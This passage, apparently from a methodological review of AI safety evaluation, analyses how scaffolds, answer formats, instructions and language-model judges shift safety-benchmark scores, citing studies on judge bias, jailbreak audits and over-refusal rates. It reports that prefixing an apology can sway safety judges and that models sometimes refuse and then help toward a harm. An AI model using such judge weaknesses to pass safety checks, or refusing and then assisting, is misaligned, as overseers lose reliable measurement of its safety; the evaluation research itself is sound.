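|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call with the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | One call splits the task into sub-questions, "workers" answer them separately, and a last call combines the results | 68.6% |

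Before collecting data, Gringras registered a 2-percentage-point margin for treating differences as negligible. The differences for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within that margin. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras had built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but the drop was still 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

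The effect of map-reduce varied widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. It lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, left the sycophancy average almost unchanged, and raised the XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4 points. The results behind that rise were mixed, because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37% instead of 57%) but Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83% instead of 94%).

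Gringras then recorded what each call contained in 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models. Half of the original questions contained recognisable answer options, but these appeared in only 0 of 150 prompts for the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The last call saw the full question and had to pick a letter using answers that the workers had usually written without seeing the options. This made a benchmark designed as a recognition task partly a writing task, although the score still came from a letter.

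### Putting the options back

Gringras added the missing options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, to test whether their absence had caused the fall. Five models answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions. Gringras left out Gemini because the program failed to read its answers more often.

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Share of loss recovered | 95% interval |
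|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 of 200 | 157 | 186 | 91% | 75% to 103% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% | 48% to 82% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% | 35% to 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% | 4% to 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% | unstable |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. Missing options seem to explain a good part of the loss on these two benchmarks, though not for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to take the options into account, which could have helped by itself, so the 60% and the remaining 40% don't cleanly separate the effects of format and reasoning.

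Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the drop in scores under map-reduce. In a separate test on 200 questions, Gringras asked five models to reason at length but kept each question and its options intact. Their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered the same models' scores on those questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

The missing-options account explains the sycophancy results less well. Under map-reduce, the share of cases in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The two changes nearly cancel in the average. To explain them, Gringras examined the sub-questions that the models wrote for their workers. When these included the user's politics, values or stated opinion, the final answer was sycophantic 75% of the time, compared with 60% otherwise. Opus's sub-questions included them about twice as often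 as Llama's. This correlation was found after the fact, but it suggests that the scaffold changed the test differently for each model, because each model wrote its own sub-questions.

### The format experiment

The format experiment used 220 items, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Five models (Gemini was again absent) answered each version both directly and through a scaffold, in which three worker calls each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. This produced 220 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 4,400 records.

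Two of the five sets of items, MMLU and "AI factual recall", were controls. MMLU is a general knowledge and reasoning exam. The AI factual recall items ask about facts such as whether a model uses self-attention. Gringras first registered these items as a sycophancy test, then realised that they did not measure sycophancy and kept them as a comparison without safety content.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
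|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scaffold made almost no difference here. Out of 1,100 answers in each condition, the models gave 772 correct or safe answers in multiple-choice format both with and without it. In open-ended format, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

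The scoring method changed along with the format. A program compared the chosen letter with an answer key, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended replies using a separate rubric for each benchmark. If Gemini rates doubtful replies as safe, the open-ended scores rise even though the models behave the same way.

The MMLU and factual recall controls cannot rule out a judge that is lenient on the safety benchmarks, as the October version acknowledges. In a February 2026 blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras argued that leniency was hard to believe as an explanation because a generally lenient judge would have produced positive gaps on these controls too. This argument has some force against a judge that is lenient about everything. But checking a factual answer against a known solution is a different task from deciding whether a reply is sycophantic,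 and a judge could be strict about one and lenient about the other. The factual recall control is also very imprecise. With only ten items, its gap of −1.0 has an interval from −16 to +15, which contains the BBQ and TruthfulQA gaps.

Differences in what the formats allow are at least as plausible an explanation. The multiple-choice sycophancy test shows the model the answer the user would like, whereas in the open version the model has to produce that answer itself. An open reply can also avoid taking a side. Sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies had almost the same average length, so short, evasive answers alone do not explain the higher open-ended score.

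On BBQ, a model can hedge in the open format. A classifier labelled 320 of the 600 open-ended replies as hedging. This matches the number of replies to questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, though the saved results don't show whether they are the same replies. In a small follow-up, Gringras told two models to name a person anyway. GPT-5.2 then gave safe replies to 8 of 10 questions and DeepSeek to 4 of 10, whereas every ordinary open-ended reply to those questions had been safe. The questions were chosen using earlier results, so these rates don't generalize to BBQ as a whole, but they suggest that the near-perfect open-ended score depends partly on models being free to avoid answering.

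The MMLU gap is in the opposite direction, as expected if seeing the right answer helps a model recognise it. Part of the gap came from three of the 50 questions, which referred to options that the open version no longer showed. Removing them reduced the gap in the direct condition from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

### A small multitrait-multimethod matrix

The experiment measured two traits, sycophancy and social bias, by two methods in the same five models, which is just enough for Campbell and Fiske's comparison. Gringras did not calculate the matrix, but gives the necessary scores, averaged over the direct and scaffolded answers:

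| Model | Sycophancy test, multiple choice | Sycophancy test, open-ended | BBQ, multiple choice | BBQ, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Higher is safer in every column. Ranking the models in each column, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks, gives these rank correlations:

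| Kind of correlation | Scores compared | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Sycophancy in both formats | 0.80 |
| Convergent | BBQ in both formats | 0.79 |
| Same-method | Sycophancy and BBQ, both multiple choice | −0.10 |
| Same-method | Sycophancy and BBQ, both open-ended | 0.53 |
| Control | Sycophancy multiple choice, BBQ open-ended | 0.53 |
| Control | Sycophancy open-ended, BBQ multiple choice | 0.00 |

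Taken at face value, this is a good result for the benchmarks. Both convergent correlations exceed all the others, so the order of the models depends more on the trait than on the format. The same-method correlations average 0.21, compared with 0.26 for the control correlations, so sharing a format did not make the two traits look more alike. Sycophancy scores shifted by almost 20 points between formats, but the order of the models stayed similar.

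Five models are too few to establish much, however. If the models' order in one format were unrelated to their order in the other, 8 of the 120 possible orders, or about 7%, would still give a correlation of at least 0.80. The result also depends on one model, GPT-5.2, which has the best multiple-choice score on sycophancy and the worst on BBQ. Without it, the multiple-choice same-method correlation rises from −0.10 to 0.80, equal to the convergent correlation for sycophancy among the remaining four models, and the matrix no longer passes.

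The BBQ ranks are especially fragile. Each percentage comes from 120 answers, so the open-ended order depends on five unsafe replies out of 600: three from Llama 4 and one each from GPT-5.2 and Mistral. In multiple choice, DeepSeek, Opus, Mistral and Llama 4 gave 116, 115, 114 and 113 correct answers, respectively, so one different answer could change the ranking.

The sycophancy scores are spread more widely, and the format affected models unequally. GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points in the open version and Opus gained 32.9. GPT-5.2 comes first in multiple choice and Opus comes first in open-ended writing, which Gringras gives as an example of format reordering models. This method variance matters when comparing models, even though the rank correlation is high. However, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% on the main study's 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions, answered directly, so the swap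 may come from the smaller selection of questions rather than the format. The order of models on those 500 questions correlates at 0.90 with the open-ended order.

Map-reduce had the opposite effect on the same benchmark. It hardly changed average sycophancy, but the five models' rankings with and without the scaffold correlated at only 0.50. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also shrank from 38 points to 16.

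### Instructions and scoring rules

The format comparison changed several things at once, but another of Gringras's experiments isolated the wording of instructions. Six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions, either directly or through chains that asked them to review their answers. The chains made the same four calls and differed only in the strength of their review instructions. The scoring and answer options stayed the same.

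The strongest instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 (Mistral). Most of the loss came from questions whose passage contains the answer. On those, the models chose "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4% when they answered directly. BBQ counts that as an error, so the models scored worse on a bias benchmark when they were more cautious about bias. The strongest instruction to look for misconceptions improved every model's TruthfulQA score, Opus's by 0.4 points and Llama 4's by 18.7.

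These shifts were very uneven, but they barely changed the order of the models. On each benchmark, only two neighbouring models swapped places, so the rank correlation between the direct answers and the strongest review was 0.94. The instructions changed the distances between models much more. The range across models grew from 8 points to 27 on BBQ and shrank from 29 points to 11 on TruthfulQA.

The scoring rule could change the conclusions drawn from the same replies. An earlier version of the analysis detected refusals in the XSTest and OR-Bench replies by searching for typical phrases, although the registered plan called for a language model judge. Gringras rescored the 11,622 replies with the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's κ of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini and a second judge, Opus 4.6, reached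 0.86 on a sample.

The disagreement mattered for four of five exploratory findings:

| Finding | Keyword classifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Worker calls that leaked harmful information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
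| Types of refusal pattern across models | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

Only the first finding held up unchanged. Gringras describes the other four as created, reversed or overstated by the keyword classifier, which tended to misclassify long explanations as partial compliance. A model or scaffold that produced more text therefore looked less safe. This is the clearest scorer effect in the study because both scorers graded the same replies. The comparison doesn't establish that the judge was right in each disputed case, and two language models could agree because they share errors.

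Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but writing style can still affect their scores, because the program that extracts the chosen letter can misread the answer in the same way. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. When Gringras changed the program to take the last valid answer instead of the first, Llama 4's BBQ accuracy rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores hardly moved. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, another program read the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence as the option letter I. The gap between two scaffolds was 48 points with this error and 15 points after Gringras fixed it.

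### Generalizability theory

A developer might combine several benchmarks into one safety score, hoping to average out such problems. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for estimating how dependable such an average would be. It treats the conditions of a test as samples from larger sets of possible conditions, called facets, and estimates how similarly test-takers would rank under other conditions from those sets.

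In Gringras's analysis the test-takers are models and the facets are scaffolds and benchmarks. The method splits the variation in scores into components. One is the stable variance between models, σ²ₘ. Others measure how far a model's relative position changes with the scaffold (σ²ₘₛ), with the benchmark (σ²ₘᵦ), or with the particular combination of the two, which also includes random error (σ²ₑ). For an average over nₛ scaffolds and nᵦ benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

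G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ/nₛ + σ²ₘᵦ/nᵦ + σ²ₑ/(nₛnᵦ))

A G of 1 means the differences between models' averages would persist under other scaffolds and benchmarks, and a G of 0 means they come entirely from the particular scaffolds and benchmarks sampled. As with correlations, a benchmark that is harder for every model by the same amount does not lower G.

With four scaffolds and four benchmarks, G was 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance between the models' averages reflected stable differences. The estimate of σ²ₘ, the variance between the models' general levels, was 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The published coefficients imply that a model's position on a particular benchmark typically departed from its general level by around 8 points, about three times as much. Gringras estimates that using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to only 0.51.

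The 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.879, because the calculation included only five models. Gemini was excluded because it lacked sycophancy data. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark gave an estimate of 0.58, and a method that handles missing data gave 0.37 with all six models. Both of those intervals also began at zero. The data are insufficient to determine whether the combined score is nearly useless or quite dependable, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on it.

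A low G would not by itself be evidence of method variance, because the four benchmarks measure different traits and each has its own format and scorer. A model might be good at avoiding social bias and bad at resisting a user's opinion. The component σ²ₘᵦ combines such real differences with any effects of the method, and the coefficient cannot separate the two because response format was not a facet in this analysis.

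### What changed between February and October

In the February version, Gringras reported a BBQ gap of +16.2 points, more than three times the later figure. The open-ended score was 99.2% in both versions, but the multiple-choice score was 83.0% in February and 94.3% in October. In the October version, Gringras gives no reason for the change.

On questions whose passage contains the answer, the published multiple-choice accuracy was 91.1% in both versions. All of the change must therefore come from the 32 ambiguous questions, where the number of correct answers rose from 243 to 311 out of 320. Four models gained 14 correct answers each and DeepSeek gained 12. Each model answered every question twice, so this is what one would expect if Gringras had corrected the answer key, or the way the program read answers, for about seven questions. New replies from the models would probably have produced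 a less regular pattern. Either way, the order of the models on BBQ did not change, so the matrix is the same with the February scores.

The revision undermines the February explanation of the gap. Gringras had attributed 76% of it to ambiguous questions, on the theory that multiple choice suppressed a correct "cannot determine" answer. This was already a little odd, because BBQ lists "unknown" among its options. In October the ambiguous questions accounted for only 21% of a much smaller gap.

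The change in G is easier to explain. In February it was 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and Gringras concluded that safety rankings reversed completely across benchmarks. The October version excludes 2,000 sycophancy records that were attributed to Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. With those records included, "Gemini" ranked second to Opus on the other three benchmarks combined but last on sycophancy, at 6.0%, when the models answered directly. Part of the apparent reversal therefore came from comparing two different models. Gringras confirms that G is still 0.00 on the data before the exclusions.

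The causal claims also became weaker. In February, Gringras treated the lack of a scaffold effect in the format experiment as proof that map-reduce lowered scores mainly by changing the format. But every worker in that experiment saw the full question, so the experiment could not show what happens when a scaffold removes the options. In the October version, Gringras acknowledges this and relies on the test that restored the options.

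The October version also describes the audit of the open-ended judge differently. The February version cited an "expert manual audit" of 30 BBQ replies, which found no lenient verdicts. According to the October version, an Opus 4.6 agent did the audit, unblinded and with no person to settle doubtful cases. In a second check, GPT-5.2 rescored 200 responses and agreed with the original scores 90% of the time, but those responses came from the main study, not the open-ended part of the format experiment. Gringras says blinded rescoring by people would be the stronger test, but has not reported one.

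## Language model judges whose errors recur across harms

Gemini 3 Flash graded all the open-ended replies in Gringras's format experiment, so an error in its grading could have affected the sycophancy, bias and misconception scores together. How much this distorts comparisons depends on whether the judge's errors raise or lower the same models' scores on every harm.

### How a judge grades a reply

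Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, tested how models respond to 500 prompts about risks to children, in twelve categories such as grooming, fraud and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Their scoring follows the usual steps, except that it uses three judges instead of one:

1. A program assembles a prompt for each judge. It contains the scoring instructions, the user's request, the reply, and four similar replies that people have already labelled as acceptable or unacceptable.
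2. Each judge returns a number from 1 (safe) to 5 (serious help with harming a child).
3. The program takes a weighted average, with weights of 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
4. A reply fails if the average is at least 1.7. A model's score is the percentage of its replies that fail.

A judge scores the whole text of a reply, so its score can depend on tone, length and layout as well as content. One judge can also dominate a panel. If Opus gives a reply 2 and the other two judges give it 1, the weighted average is exactly 1.7 and the reply fails. A one-point error by Opus can therefore reverse a verdict in any of the twelve categories. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold to match human labels as closely as possible.

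### How a bias becomes method variance

If a judge rates replies as safer when they open with an apology, a model that apologises regardless of topic gains an advantage in fraud, self-harm and privacy scores over a model that seldom apologises.

To put numbers on this with the earlier equation for one score, let 0.6 of the variance come from how the model handles the harm, 0.3 from its style and 0.1 from random noise. Style has the same effect on every harm. Two scores then correlate as follows:

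| Scores compared | Shared source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated harms, one judge | Style | 0.3 |
| Two unrelated harms, two judges with the same bias | Style | 0.3 |
| One harm, two judges with the same bias | Harm and style | 0.9 |
| One harm, two judges with unrelated biases | Harm | 0.6 |

The two judges with the same bias agree at 0.9, although only 60% of the variance in their scores comes from the harm. Treating their agreement as a measure of validity would mistake the shared bias for accuracy about the harm. The bias would not show up in Campbell and Fiske's matrix either. The gap between the same-method and control correlations normally shows the size of the method effect, but here it is zero, because two unrelated harms correlate at 0.3 whether one judge scores both or each judge scores one.

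Averaging ten such judges reduces the noise but not the bias, so the share of variance from the harm rises only from 60% to 66%. Averaging over harms can make the combined score more vulnerable to a biased judge than any of the scores that went into it. In the mean of ten unrelated harms, the variance from the harms falls to 0.06 and the noise to 0.01, but the style component stays at 0.3 because it is the same for every harm. Style then accounts for 81% of the variance in the "overall safety" score, or 47% if the harms correlate at 0.5 with each other.

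### Apologies, length and other artefacts

These weights are invented. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how strongly real judges respond to artefacts, which are features of a text that don't affect its safety. They used 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Half of the pairs were about the last topic. Eleven judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families chose the safer reply in each pair or rated the two equally safe.

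In one test, the judge compared a reply with a copy of itself containing the artefact, so the correct answer was always a tie. The score was the percentage of wins for the altered copy minus the percentage of losses. A more realistic test compared replies from two different models and measured how much a model's win rate changed when all its replies contained the artefact.

| Artefact | Copy of the same reply: range across judges | Change in a model's win rate: range across judges |
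|---|---|---|
| Apology and refusal placed before the reply | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Appearing first in the pair | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| False claim of an authoritative source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording with the same meaning | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer, though the rest of the reply was unchanged. In the comparison between models, an apology added 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 13 with GPT-4o, but subtracted 8 with Command R. So the choice of judge determines whether a model that apologises more looks safer or less safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant pooled the five topics, so their results don't show whether the gain is the same for each harm, which the worked example assumes.

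Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found something similar to an apology followed by full compliance in ordinary replies. A common failure in their tests was for a model to decline the request and then give useful help towards the same harm.

Position had the largest effect on win rates, but it need not favour one model, because an evaluator can present each pair in both orders and average the results. Length hardly mattered, despite many warnings that judges prefer long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the longer answers in earlier studies often contained more information, whereas their own changes affected only the wording.

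Agreement with human labels was a poor guide to which judges would be least affected by artefacts. Command R Plus was the least affected by apologies, yet it tied for the lowest agreement with human labels, at 62%. Based on the published scores for the eleven judges, the correlation between agreement with human labels and the size of the apology effect on win rates was only 0.15, with a wide 95% interval (−0.50 to 0.69) because there were so few judges. The relation may be weak because safe replies in the labelled data often contain apologies, so a judge can match the human labels by detecting the apology.

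The researchers also tried three juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. The most robust one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite position biases. It reduced the effects of the artefacts, but apologies and position still influenced its verdicts. The researchers chose its members using the same tests they then used to evaluate it, so the improvement could be smaller on new data. All three juries agreed with people 70% or 71% of the time, no better than the best single judge.

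These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger judges seem less sensitive to such features. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on a set of deliberately misleading pairs of general answers. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but only 12% to 15% from the larger MiniMax models. Adding meaningless padding swayed Qwen3-1.7B 55% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13% of the time.

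### A human audit under adversarial conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people in a harder setting, where someone is trying to defeat a model's safety training. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, using five approaches that ranged from asking plainly to automated searches for a wording that works. People labelled 6,642 of the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. Labellers rated willingness to comply, so even instructions that wouldn't work could count as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95% of them.

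The four judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) were all built for judging safety. On a balanced set of 2,746 replies, where guessing would be right half the time, their average accuracy was only 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. With plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem, because for replies from Llama, JailJudge ranked a random harmful reply above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the approach.

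These figures look worse than they would in ordinary use because of how the researchers chose the replies. To save effort, they had people label only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. By the published counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages reversed, but it also reports that higher ratings were rarer, which is possible only if most replies were harmless.) The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases, and the audit cannot show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

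False alarms still have a large effect on published success rates. Researchers usually count an attempt as successful if the judge flags any of the replies, so an approach that collects thousands of replies has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. The audit multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. In its main example, the approach with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT did not flag.

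The four judges also tended to fail on the same replies. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy on those replies would have stayed near 54%. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### How many opinions a panel contains

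If the errors of k judges correlate at φ on average, the judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. On the main dataset, the models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the majority human label only 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

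Ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did somewhat better, amounting to 3.5 effective judges when picking the better of two answers. Asking one judge repeatedly adds much less. When Yang, Hou and Yang took the majority of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

None of these three tasks involved grading harm, but a small comparison in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) did. In one of its five scenarios, two large general-purpose models agreed closely (κ = 0.80), while LlamaGuard-3 agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. A vote among the three would nearly always follow the two large models. The agreement figures are consistent with those two being right, but also with their sharing a bias like the one in the worked example.

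### Halo effects

A judge often rates one reply on several qualities, and a general impression of the reply can affect all the ratings, as Thorndike found with ratings of teachers. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used Campbell and Fiske's matrix to look for this effect in ratings of news summaries. The traits were coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the methods were human experts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test-takers were the 17 systems that wrote the summaries. Xiao and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of systems two scores put in the same order.

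Averaging the entries of their matrix by type gives:

| Kind of correlation | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent: same quality, judge and experts | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Control: different qualities, judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Same-method: different qualities, same judge | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Both judges fail the same-method comparison, because their ratings of different qualities agree better with each other than with the experts' ratings of the same quality. The small gap between the first two rows is a more serious problem, because it shows that GPT-4's ratings of a quality predicted the experts' ratings of that quality only slightly better than its ratings of the other three did. Its coherence ratings even correlated more strongly with the experts' fluency ratings (0.75) than with their coherence ratings (0.65).

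The experts' ratings of different qualities correlated less, at 0.52 on average, but their ratings of coherence and relevance still correlated at 0.69. Some of this overlap is genuine, since a system that writes well probably does well on several qualities.

More recent judges may show no more halo than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark student essays, and measured halo as the correlation that remained between marks for different qualities after a statistical model adjusted for the essay's level and the marker's severity. A first analysis suggested that judges had at least as much halo as trained markers, but it compared different essays and different marking schemes. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same two sets of essays, the median judge's halo was 0.19 and 0.37. The human markers had 0.36 and 0.47 on one set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. Sunkavalli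 considers the question open because the results changed so much with the method of analysis.

Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges. Separate calls are therefore useful for a safety rubric with several criteria, but they would not remove a judge's preference for apologies or fluent writing, because every call would still contain the same reply.

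### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour text from related models, which would improve those models' scores on every harm it grades. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared replies to 194 general prompts for every pair of families. The replies from a judge's own family always came from a different model than the judge.

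Awuni and colleagues compared how much support the same replies received from the judge in their own model family and from the other three judges. All four families had an advantage with their own judge, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Adjusting for length, similarity of style and human preferences did not reduce this advantage. Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi unbiased on a simpler measure, which is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others. But that measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's replies, so Qwen's judge may have preferred Qwen's replies because they were better.

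Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Judges assigned higher probabilities to the words of related models, and controlling for this cut the estimated preference by 61%. A medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), is consistent with this explanation. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that the judges were responding to the text rather than to the model's name.

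Not all the evidence shows that models prefer their own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable self-preference in data on "AI-AI bias", only a general preference for text written by models. A preference that all judges share for all models' writing would not by itself favour one developer.

*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) is a rare test, on a safety topic, of whether judges favor their own model family. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 messages in simulated conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, and a judge from each company graded all of them from 0 to 5. Gemini scored its own family's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT and Claude each scored their own family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman interpret as mild self-criticism.

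These gaps mix self-preference with general severity. Gemini was the most lenient judge overall, with an average of 4.56, and Claude the strictest, with 3.67. Since each company supplied a third of the messages, the overall averages imply what each judge's gap was on the other companies' messages:

| Judge | Gap on own family's messages | Gap on other messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
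| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

After adjusting for each judge's overall severity, less than half of Gemini's apparent self-preference remains, and Claude shows the largest preference for its own family. This may not be bias, because Claude gave Gemini's messages especially low scores, averaging 2.68, and those scores may have been accurate. The only human reference was one psychologist, who had helped design the test. Gemini's ratings for the handling of crises were 1.89 points more lenient than the psychologist's, and an equally weighted average of the three judges would include part of that error.

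### Agreement between newer judges and people

Recent language model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is the best argument for using them. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues checked their child-safety panel against parents' labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, six people checked Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on whether replies broke a given rule. *ScopeBench* (2026), on awareness of cultural norms, used GPT-5.5 to classify replies as appropriate, evasive or harmful.

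| Subject | κ between judge and people | κ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Undesirable dynamics | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Cultural norms | 0.72 | 0.78 |

A Claude judge did even better in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), where its κ with one annotator on 185 replies was 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal. These figures are far above those in the adversarial audit. The judges are newer and more capable, and the replies were not limited to those that another judge had flagged.

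Agreement between model judges and human raters varies with the question being judged. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a jury of three models graded replies to users with signs of psychosis. Its κ with clinical raters was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, and 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. People can find such judgements difficult too. Two annotators in *PsychoSafe* (2026) agreed at 0.85 on whether a reply was a refusal, but at only 0.20 on how well it was grounded in psychology. Labels from people who agree so little cannot do much to validate a judge.

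High agreement can also come from cues that happen to correlate with the right answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that predictors using only the surface form of answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They argue that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and change it when a small edit does. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's artefacts test only the first requirement. A judge that called every pair a tie would pass their test with identical replies, even though it could not tell a better reply from a worse one.

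Judges have a clearer advantage over keyword rules. A rule that counts any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal would misclassify every harmful reply that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant prefixed with an apology, whereas some of their judges were hardly affected. Gringras's rescoring of refusals also favours judges, though there were no human labels to settle the disagreements.

Overall agreement does not reveal whether a judge's errors favour particular models. For that, an evaluator has to compare the judge with people separately for each model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) did so on factual questions, with GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge:

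| Model | Complete recall, human labels | Complete recall, judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | +0.9 |

The judge was slightly lenient with every model and most lenient with itself, but this did not change the models' ranking. Its error varied by about 1 point between models, while the best and worst models were 9 points apart. Factual questions have known answers, so errors could be larger and vary more between models when a judge decides whether a reply is harmful.

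## Five harm benchmarks with their prompts and scorers exchanged

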